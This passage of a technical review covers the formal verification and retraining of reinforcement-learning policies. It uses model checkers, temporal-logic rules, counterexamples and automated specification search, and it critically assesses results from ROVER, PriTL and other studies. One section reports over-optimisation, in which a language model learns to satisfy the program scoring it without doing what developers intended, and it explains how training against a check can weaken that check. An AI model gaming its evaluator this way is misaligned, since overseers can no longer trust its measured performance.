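| none | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| distance potential | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| collision potential | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| avoidance rule | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues conclude that none of the four versions is safe. The avoidance rule ended the collisions, but the agent then kept dodging the opponent and stopped reaching the goal.

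Shaping the reward with a distance potential removed most collisions, although this kind of shaping doesn't change which policy is best. This suggests that incomplete learning caused many of the original collisions, but the opponent's behaviour may also have differed between versions.

The probabilities from PRISM are weaker evidence than the collision rates. They are probabilities of reaching the goal, so they don't measure collisions. The chain's states record the agent's cell but not the opponent's, so the chain doesn't have the Markov property. The result of 0.1 also conflicts with the training records. With the distance potential, the agent's mean reward at the end of training was 29, which is possible only if it reached the goal in more than half of its episodes. A chain that included both positions would have at most 36 × 36 = 1,296 states, few enough to check exactly, and would allow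 a query about collisions.

### ROVER: six rules and a new reward

In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) carried out a full round of revision on a driving game and a simulated TurtleBot. In their method, called ROVER in the current version of the paper, regulators write the rules and score the policy, and designers then retrain it.

ROVER uses a program to test 100 recorded runs against each rule instead of using model checking, so the percentages are estimates with a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The rules are written in signal temporal logic (STL), which gives each run a score as well as a pass or fail. The score is positive if the run meets the rule and negative if the run breaks it. For a speed limit, for example, the score is the smallest value of the limit minus the car's speed during the run.

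The rules for the driving game, Mario Kart, were:

- **Speed limit:** the car always stays below 90 km/h.
- **Stay on track:** if the car leaves the track, it returns within 60 steps.
- **Wait to accelerate:** once the car starts a sharp turn, it doesn't accelerate until it has almost stopped turning.

The rules for the TurtleBot were:

- **No sharp turns:** if the robot turns sharply, then within 50 steps it begins a stretch of at least 5 steps of gentle turning or driving straight.
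- **Timed completion:** the robot reaches the goal within 800 steps.
- **Don't linger:** if the robot comes within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, it is at least 0.5 metres away again within 50 steps.

In the game, the designers increased the penalties for speeding and for long stretches off the track. The TurtleBot's reward already included a term for facing the goal, a penalty for being close to obstacles, and a large reward or penalty at the end of the run. The designers increased the obstacle penalty and added a small penalty for changes in angular acceleration to encourage smoother turns.

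| Rule | Runs that met it before | Runs that met it after | Worst score before | Worst score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Stay on track | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Wait to accelerate | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| No sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Timed completion | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Don't linger | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

At one point the paper gives 18% as the initial figure for the rule against lingering, but this appears to be an error, because 18% is the figure for timed completion. The results table lists 45% for lingering, which also fits the 49% relative increase in the abstract of the earlier version.

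The rule against lingering has the same form as "whenever near, leave soon" in an earlier section, so the 45% and 67% estimate the probability that a run contains no long visit to an obstacle. The worst case hardly changed. If the scores are in metres, a score of −0.23 means that in at least one run the robot stayed within 0.27 metres of an obstacle for 50 steps in a row. After retraining, this distance was 0.28 metres.

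It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new rewards. Sanano and colleagues describe the first TurtleBot policy as under-trained after 500 episodes, and the second was trained for a few hundred more. They did not train a policy with the old reward for as long as the second one. Longer training would easily explain why timed completion tripled even though neither reward change encouraged speed. The designers also changed two reward terms at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

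Sanano and colleagues then ran both policies on a real TurtleBot3 at half speed, in an area of 2.5 by 2.5 metres, a quarter the size of the simulated area. Both reached the goal. The retrained policy took a smoother path, though the robot turned more often than in simulation. They report no rule scores for the real robot, so we don't know whether it lingers less near obstacles under the retrained policy.

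### Changes that leave the reward alone

Penalties are hard to set because they express a limit as a deduction from the reward. Other methods leave the task reward unchanged and use the results of a check to change the training or the finished policy.

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* revises the training by having the agent practise on counterexamples. The agent trains as usual while a statistical test monitors how often it reaches an unsafe state. If the rate appears to be above a set limit, training pauses. The algorithm builds a small MDP from the recorded runs, grouping similar states, and extracts several counterexamples from it. Each counterexample becomes a small simulation in which the agent practises and is penalised for reaching an unsafe state. Training in the real environment then resumes with the original reward.

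The table gives the share of training episodes without a safety violation, and the reward.

| Environment | Safe episodes, ordinary training | Safe episodes, with counterexamples | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.924 | 0.99 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Continuous version of the grid | 0.548 | 0.687 | 0.753 | 0.78 |
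| Mars rover | 0.681 | 0.775 | 0.947 | 0.86 |

The abstract reports that safety violations fell by 40.3% on average, but that number is the average relative increase in safe episodes. Violations fell by about 29% on average, based on the figures in the table.

These results concern safety during training, and the finished policies may differ less. The method guarantees that training eventually converges to a policy that has the highest possible reward and meets the safety requirement, but only if such a policy exists. In the two-route example, the only policy with the highest reward takes the short route, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the safety requirement rules out that route.

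In *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, Raviv and colleagues (2023) train an agent for a period, then take its preferred action in each state and pass the resulting system to a model checker that ignores probabilities. If the check fails, they use the counterexample as a demonstration for the agent. A second model checker, PRISM, then computes the policy's probability of reaching the goal, and the cycle repeats until the probability is high enough.

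A counterexample is normally a run that goes wrong, so it seems an odd thing to imitate. The usual solution is to check the claim that the goal is never reached, because a counterexample to that claim is a run that reaches the goal. The paper doesn't say whether Raviv and colleagues did this.

They tested the method on Frozen Lake with grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20. Ordinary training almost never produced a policy that could reach the goal. With demonstrations, the success probability was clearly higher, especially on less slippery ice, although their chart only goes up to 0.5. They don't give the best achievable probability, so we can't tell how much the policies could still improve. The method is better suited to a policy that has not yet learned its task than to one that has learned it with an unwanted habit.

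*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) keeps the reward and adds a PCTL requirement that the policy must meet. The algorithm starts from a policy that meets the requirement. In each state in turn, it discards the actions that would bring the probability below the required minimum, then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected return. It stops when no single allowed change would raise the expected return.

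In the two-route example, the requirement `P>=0.97 [ !"crash" U "goal" ]` excludes the short route, where the probability of reaching the goal without crashing is 0.961. The robot then has to take the clear route, and the designer doesn't have to work out a penalty. If only the short route exists, no policy meets the requirement, and the designer learns this at the start instead of getting a robot that gives up on reaching the goal.

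The algorithm can get stuck because it changes only one action at a time, and sometimes two have to change together to improve the return. Makarova and Abbas tested it on models with four and six states, small enough to find the best policy by trying every one. On the six-state model, the basic algorithm missed the best policy under one requirement, which was to reach a goal with probability at least 0.85 without first entering a hazard. When it could also make random changes, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

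**Editing the network.** In the study by Gross in which language models write the weights of policy networks, COOL-MC checks each network. If the network violates a requirement, the language model receives the computed probability, the network's actions in up to 200 states, and one simulated run. It then edits the weights, and COOL-MC checks the network again. One requirement was that a taxi must finish two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel:

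`P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]`

Only one of the 24 runs in the study needed this kind of repair. In that run, described in an earlier section, an edit raised the share of states in which the network agreed with the optimal actions from 37.9% to 98.4%, but lowered the probability of meeting the fuel requirement from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1.

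This example illustrates why step 5 has to include specifications that the old policy met. It is limited evidence for repair, because it is a single case and the network did not come from reinforcement learning. Gross suggests that the same procedure could repair trained policies but has not tested it on any.

### Structuring the reward before training

Some mistakes in a reward can be found before training. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, describes a car penalized for waiting and for crashing. If a permanent obstacle blocks the only road, the total penalty for waiting may eventually exceed the penalty for a crash, and the car learns to drive into the obstacle. With the penalties from the two-route example, −1 per step and −20 for a crash, this could happen once the wait exceeds 20 steps.

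Gu proposes writing the reward as an automaton, a small machine with a few states that keeps separate scores for safety, progress and comfort. In the normal state, all three scores rise steadily. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton switches to a state in which the safety score falls and the other two stay the same, so the car can't earn progress or comfort points while driving dangerously. Two other states lower the progress score when the car moves away from its goal and the comfort score when it accelerates or turns too hard.

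Because the reward is now a formal model, Gu can analyse it together with a model of the car in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. One query tests whether the weighted sum of the three scores is ever positive while the car is too close to an obstacle. If it is, rewards for progress and comfort can outweigh the penalty for danger, and the designer can adjust the weights. The queries took less than 20 seconds.

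Gu tested the automaton in a single traffic scenario, a left turn at an intersection. Training took 20 episodes with the automaton and 500 with an ordinary reward function. With a safety shield (a filter that blocks unsafe actions) added, training took 20 episodes with either.

The automaton itself may contain the kind of mistake it is meant to prevent. In Gu's example, a collision divides the safety score by a large number, such as 100, which penalizes the car only if its score is positive. If the car has been too close to an obstacle for so long that its score is −50, a collision would raise the score to −0.5. A query that compares the scores before and after a collision could detect this mistake, and subtracting a fixed amount instead of dividing would avoid it.

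### Does training against a specification spoil it as a test?

Designers often use the same specification to change a policy and to judge the result. One objection is that this makes the specification a worse test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general problem as over-optimisation, in which reinforcement learning optimises so strongly that a language model can learn to satisfy the program that scores its outputs without doing what its developers wanted.

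Exact model checking still gives a correct result after retraining. If the expected number of moves within 0.5 metres of an obstacle is 0, the robot never makes such a move in the model. But the designer cares about the distance only as a proxy for something else, such as the risk from opening doors. Before the penalty, a robot that stayed out of the 0.5-metre zone probably kept well away from walls in general. After training with the penalty, it may drive 0.51 metres from every wall, so the same result is weaker evidence that the robot is safe from doors.

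*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends measuring performance on the main task and on other specifications, because improving one specification can harm both. A stricter version holds back some specifications, so nobody uses them to choose a reward or guide training. For the two-route robot, a designer could train with a penalty for moves within 0.5 metres and hold back the number of moves within 0.6 metres, the crash probability and the expected length of a run.

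Gross checked the six taxi networks for two jobs against the fuel requirement, which had not been used to write them. Four met it with probability 1 and two with probability 0.

In ROVER, the closest thing to a held-back specification is the rule about waiting to accelerate, because the designers added no reward term for it. The share of runs that met it rose from 87% to 95%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among the runs that broke it, the average score fell from −1.56 to −2.13, so the remaining violations were more serious.

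If the designer holds back an important safety requirement from training, training can't help the policy meet it. A better approach is to train on the requirement and hold back variations of it, such as other distances, starting positions or floor plans. If the designer uses the model to guide training, for example through counterexamples, the policy may come to depend on errors in the model. A final check with different transition probabilities can reveal this dependence.

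Once a failure on a held-back specification leads to another round of revision, that specification has also become part of the training, and the designer needs a new one for the next test. Sanano and colleagues prefer to let designers see the rules, so that both sides can refine them together. A regulator could do this and still hold something back by publishing each rule but keeping some of the test conditions private.

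## Can the method find a tendency that nobody thought to ask about?

A model checker evaluates only the specifications it receives, and these can use only labels that someone has defined. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) treat specifications as the starting point for all work of this kind. If nobody suspects that a robot follows walls, nobody writes `P=? [ F "wall" ]`, and the robot can pass every check while still following walls.

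A tendency can escape in three ways:

- **The formula is missing.** The labels exist, but nobody has combined them in the right way. A program can search for the formula.
- **The label is missing.** For example, the model records the distance to the nearest person, but nobody has defined "near a person".
- **The information is missing.** One robot in an earlier section preferred the second target on its list. If a model stores the targets' positions but not their order on the list, no label or formula can express this preference, and the modeller has to extend the model.

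### Running templates over every label

The simplest search takes a few formula templates and fills in every label. Here are five templates, where a and b stand for labels:

| Template | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `P=? [ F a ]` | the run reaches a |
| `P=? [ F G a ]` | the run ends up in a for good |
| `R{a}=? [ F "end" ]` | expected number of steps in a |
| `P=? [ !a U b ]` | the run reaches b without visiting a first |
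| `P=? [ G (a => F b) ]` | b follows every visit to a |

With 20 labels, the three templates for single labels give 3 × 20 = 60 queries. The other two templates use ordered pairs of labels. There are 20 × 19 = 380 such pairs, so these templates give 760 queries, for a total of 820. At the speed Storm reached on the James Bond chain (0.28 seconds per query), all 820 would take about four minutes. Computing the minimum and maximum over all policies would add 1,640 queries on the full MDP, which is possible only if the MDP fits in memory.

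A program can also create labels. The policy in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* has 47 inputs. If the program defined "top quarter" and "bottom quarter" for each input, the 94 labels would produce 17,766 queries. This helps when a label based on a single input is enough to reveal the tendency, but not when the label has to combine several inputs.

A search like this usually produces a long list of differences from the baseline, but the same tendency can appear on the list many times, so the list's length is a poor measure of how many tendencies the policy has. The "side" and "middle" policies from the first section choose different actions in only one state, but five of the six queries there gave different answers. Adding similar labels, such as "within 1 metre" and "within 2 metres", makes the list longer without any change in the policy.

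It is better to sort the differences by size and examine the largest first. The probability of ever being beside the wall differs by 0.889 between the two policies, which is clearly worth investigating. A difference of 0.001 may be exact and still not matter. If the probabilities are estimated from sampled runs, small differences may also be due to chance. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 820 comparisons produce 41 false alarms on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 51,991 runs are enough to estimate all 820 probabilities to within 0.01 of their true values with 95% confidence, compared with 18,445 runs for a single probability.

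### Learning a formula from labelled states

A program can also learn a formula from examples. Rens, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*, introduced an algorithm for this called Learn-pCTL. It needs a model that describes states by relations between objects, such as "X is on Y". It also needs a probability threshold, a step limit, and some states that an expert has marked as safe or dangerous. The algorithm looks for formulas that are true in every safe example and in no dangerous one:

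1. Start with a general formula, such as "with probability at least 0.9, some object is on another within 3 steps".
2. Use a model checker to compute which states satisfy it.
3. If a safe example doesn't satisfy it, drop the formula and all its more specific versions, which would fail too.
4. If every safe example satisfies it and no dangerous one does, save it as a solution.
5. Make the formula more specific by adding a relation, making two variables refer to the same object, naming a particular object, or changing "eventually" to "always". Then return to step 2, up to a maximum length.

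Rens and colleagues tested whether Learn-pCTL could find a hidden safety rule in a simulated warehouse with six objects, which could be containers of water, containers of rubidium, or separators. Rubidium explodes on contact with water. Under the rule, a state is safe if, with probability at least 0.9, a rubidium container can be on top of a separator that is on top of a water container within three steps. Learn-pCTL found this rule in every setup, even from four safe examples and no dangerous ones. It considered between 253 and 386 candidate formulas on average.

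The method could not learn a rule containing "or", because its formula language cannot express one. When a state was safe if two rubidium containers or two water containers touched, the method produced no formula from eight safe and four dangerous examples.

In these experiments, a formula counts as true in a state if some policy can make it true, so the result describes what is possible in the warehouse. To analyze a known policy, the algorithm first removes every action the policy doesn't choose. This version requires a deterministic policy without memory, and Rens and colleagues describe it but don't test it. In their example, a robot turns left when it meets another robot, and the algorithm returns the formula "no crash within 10 minutes with probability at least 0.5". An expert then makes the robot turn right, and the probability in the formula rises to 0.7. But the probability threshold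 is an input, so the algorithm can't find 0.5 or 0.7 itself. The query `P=?` would give the probability directly.

The examples are a bigger limitation for finding unexpected tendencies. An expert who marks states as dangerous already has a concern, and the algorithm only helps express that concern as a formula.

### Searching for a formula that separates two policies

Comparing policies doesn't require anyone to mark states. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, start from two groups of Markov chains, which could come from policies before and after retraining. Their tool, PriTL, goes through LTL formulas from shortest to longest, and PRISM computes each formula's probability in every chain. Let p be the lowest probability in the first group and n the highest in the second. If p − n is above 0.05, the formula φ separates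 the groups, and PriTL returns

P > (p + n)/2 [ φ ]

It also tries joining formulas with "and" and "or".

Suppose the first group contains only the "side" policy and the second only the "middle" policy. The room has four labels, which with their negations give 8 basic statements. Each can stand alone or follow `X`, `F` or `G`, so there are 32 formulas of at most two symbols (a negated label counts as one). The policies differ most on `F "wall"`, which has probability 1 under "side" and 0.111 under "middle", so the result is `P>0.56 [ F "wall" ]`. The method can find this tendency without anyone suspecting that the wall matters, as long as someone has defined the label "wall".

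Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on an 8 × 8 Frozen Lake with two camps (a and b) and holes (h). Each group had 10 chains from policies trained with Q-learning.

| First group's task | Second group's task | Formula found | Formulas checked | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a | `P>0.76 [ G !h ]` | 24 of 24 | 1.8 |
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a, or avoid holes | `P>0.76 [ !h U a ]` | 110 of 186 | 3.4 |
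| reach both camps, avoid holes | reach one camp, avoid holes | `P>0.5 [ F a ] & P>0.99 [ F b ]` | 476 of 7,314 | 24.1 |

Even with three labels, the number of possible formulas grows quickly as the formulas get longer. There are 186 formulas of at most three symbols with three labels, and there would be 5,320 with 20 labels.

The shortest formula may also leave out the most important difference. Another test compared optimal and suboptimal policies for visiting camp a and then camp b. With 10 policies in total, PriTL returned only a formula about reaching b. With more policies, the formula included reaching both camps but still didn't specify the order.

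A single unusual policy can hide a difference between the groups, because p and n are the most extreme values in their groups. If nine of ten policies in the first group always follow the wall and the tenth never does, p is 0 and `F "wall"` doesn't separate the groups. PriTL also can't find a tendency that both groups share. One way to find such a tendency is to compare the trained policies with equally successful policies that a model checker has computed.

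A search that finds nothing can also be informative. Roy and colleagues compared two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets, and PriTL found no formula for the largest versions. Because the search covers every formula up to its limits, this result means that no single formula with at most six symbols and at most two nested temporal operators has a probability more than 0.05 higher in the first version than in the second.

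### Asking a language model for proposals

Language models can also propose specifications. *Formalizing and validating properties in Asmeta with Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)* (2026) describes an assistant that lists the three most important properties of a formal model, though it may get the syntax wrong. In a study by Wu and Lee, covered in the review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4 wrote properties for UPPAAL models. Wu and Lee recommend that developers write their own list first and then use the language model to find properties they missed.

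A false proposal does little harm if a model checker can test it. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) used Storm to grade three open language models on questions about seven small environments, such as which action is best in a state and how likely the goal is from there. Qwen3.5 scored 85%, Gemma 4 31B 70%, and the small Gemma 3 1B 43%, below the 51% for random answers. These questions are about the best possible behaviour in an environment, so the scores don't show how well the models would describe a particular trained policy.

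In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and looked for changes in its behaviour during training. Some hypotheses came from language models that summarised the recorded games. For others, they ran the game text through a separate network and found features of that network's internal activity that became more or less common over the course of training.

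Yan and colleagues judged the hypotheses in two ways. Three developers of the game environment rated whether each was worth exploring. Then a language model had to put two short excerpts in order, one from early in training and one from late, both with and without being shown the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the model's accuracy.

| Source of hypotheses | Rated worth exploring | Passed the prediction test |
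|---|---|---|
| Summaries by language models | 90% | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of similar features | 85% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 |

The experts gave their highest ratings to the source that did worst on the test, so a plausible proposal still needs to be measured. But the test may be unfair to the summaries. The excerpts were 250 tokens long, while a whole game was about 50,000, so a correct hypothesis about long-term strategy could easily fail.

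One successful hypothesis, about the policy adopting a Napoleonic persona with royal titles, improved accuracy by 46.8 percentage points. Hardly anyone would have defined a label for this tendency in advance.

### What watching runs and maps can reveal

People can notice things that nobody has defined. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. They note that human judgement can apply to any task but is expensive. Formal checks are easy to repeat, but someone has to write the criterion before the run, and that criterion may not represent the task well.

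A visit map, which shows how often the policy visits each state, also needs no labels. For a finite chain, we can compute it exactly from equations like those in the first section. These are the expected numbers of visits per run in the room:

| State | Always "side" | Always "middle" |
|---|---|---|
| open | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| wall | 1.25 | 0.11 |

Someone who had never thought about walls would notice the second row. But a map of positions leaves out order and timing, so it wouldn't show that a robot always waits before a doorway or visits two rooms in a fixed order.

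Summaries of recorded runs can include tendencies that nobody asked about. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a program to turn observations and actions into text, then had GPT-4 Turbo summarise 50 runs of each of seven agents. One agent crossed a grid with moving obstacles and reached its goal in all 500 test runs. According to the summary, it avoided obstacles reliably, but when obstacles were close together it sometimes took longer routes or made unnecessary turns, which the success rate does not measure. The summaries largely agreed with those of six experts.

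*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a user study in which people predicted an agent's next action more accurately with a language model's explanation than without one. Prediction accuracy is a better test of an explanation than whether people liked it.

Watching a policy run is a poor way to find rare behaviour, because 50 runs may not include it. A template search on the exact Markov chain would find the behaviour, provided a label for it exists.

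### Turning a pattern into a specification

Observation is therefore most useful for suggesting what to check, and model checking for measuring it. The summary's "unnecessary turns when obstacles are close together" could become a measurement as follows:

1. Define a label for the situation. For example, "crowded" could mean that two obstacles are within two cells of the agent.
2. Define what to count. One reward structure, "crowded", gives 1 for each move made in a crowded state, and another, "crowded_turn", gives 1 for each turn made there.
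3. Compute the share of moves in crowded states that are turns: `R{"crowded_turn"}=? [ F "end" ] / R{"crowded"}=? [ F "end" ]`.
4. Compare the expected number of turns with a baseline, such as the lowest number among equally successful policies.
5. Repeat the queries for policies from other seeds.

If no exact model is available, researchers need new runs to measure a pattern they have noticed. People tend to notice a pattern in runs where it happens to be unusually strong, so measuring it in those same runs would exaggerate its strength.

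Someone may recognise a pattern without being able to write it as a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a method in which the user only has to accept or reject runs. The method keeps a list of all formulas, up to a certain size, that fit the answers so far. It then picks two of them, constructs a run that satisfies only one, and shows that run to the user.

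In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. The method found the correct formula after 20 answers, or 16 when given a hint in plain English. Across 36 target formulas, it needed at most 6.2 questions on average after ten initial runs. A simulated user answered the questions in these tests. A real person might make mistakes, and one wrong answer would permanently remove the correct formula from the list.

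The method's formulas are about single runs and contain no probabilities. To measure how often a policy follows the delivery rule, we can put the formula inside PRISM's probability operator:

`P=? [ G ("pickup" => X (!"pickup" U "deliver")) ]`
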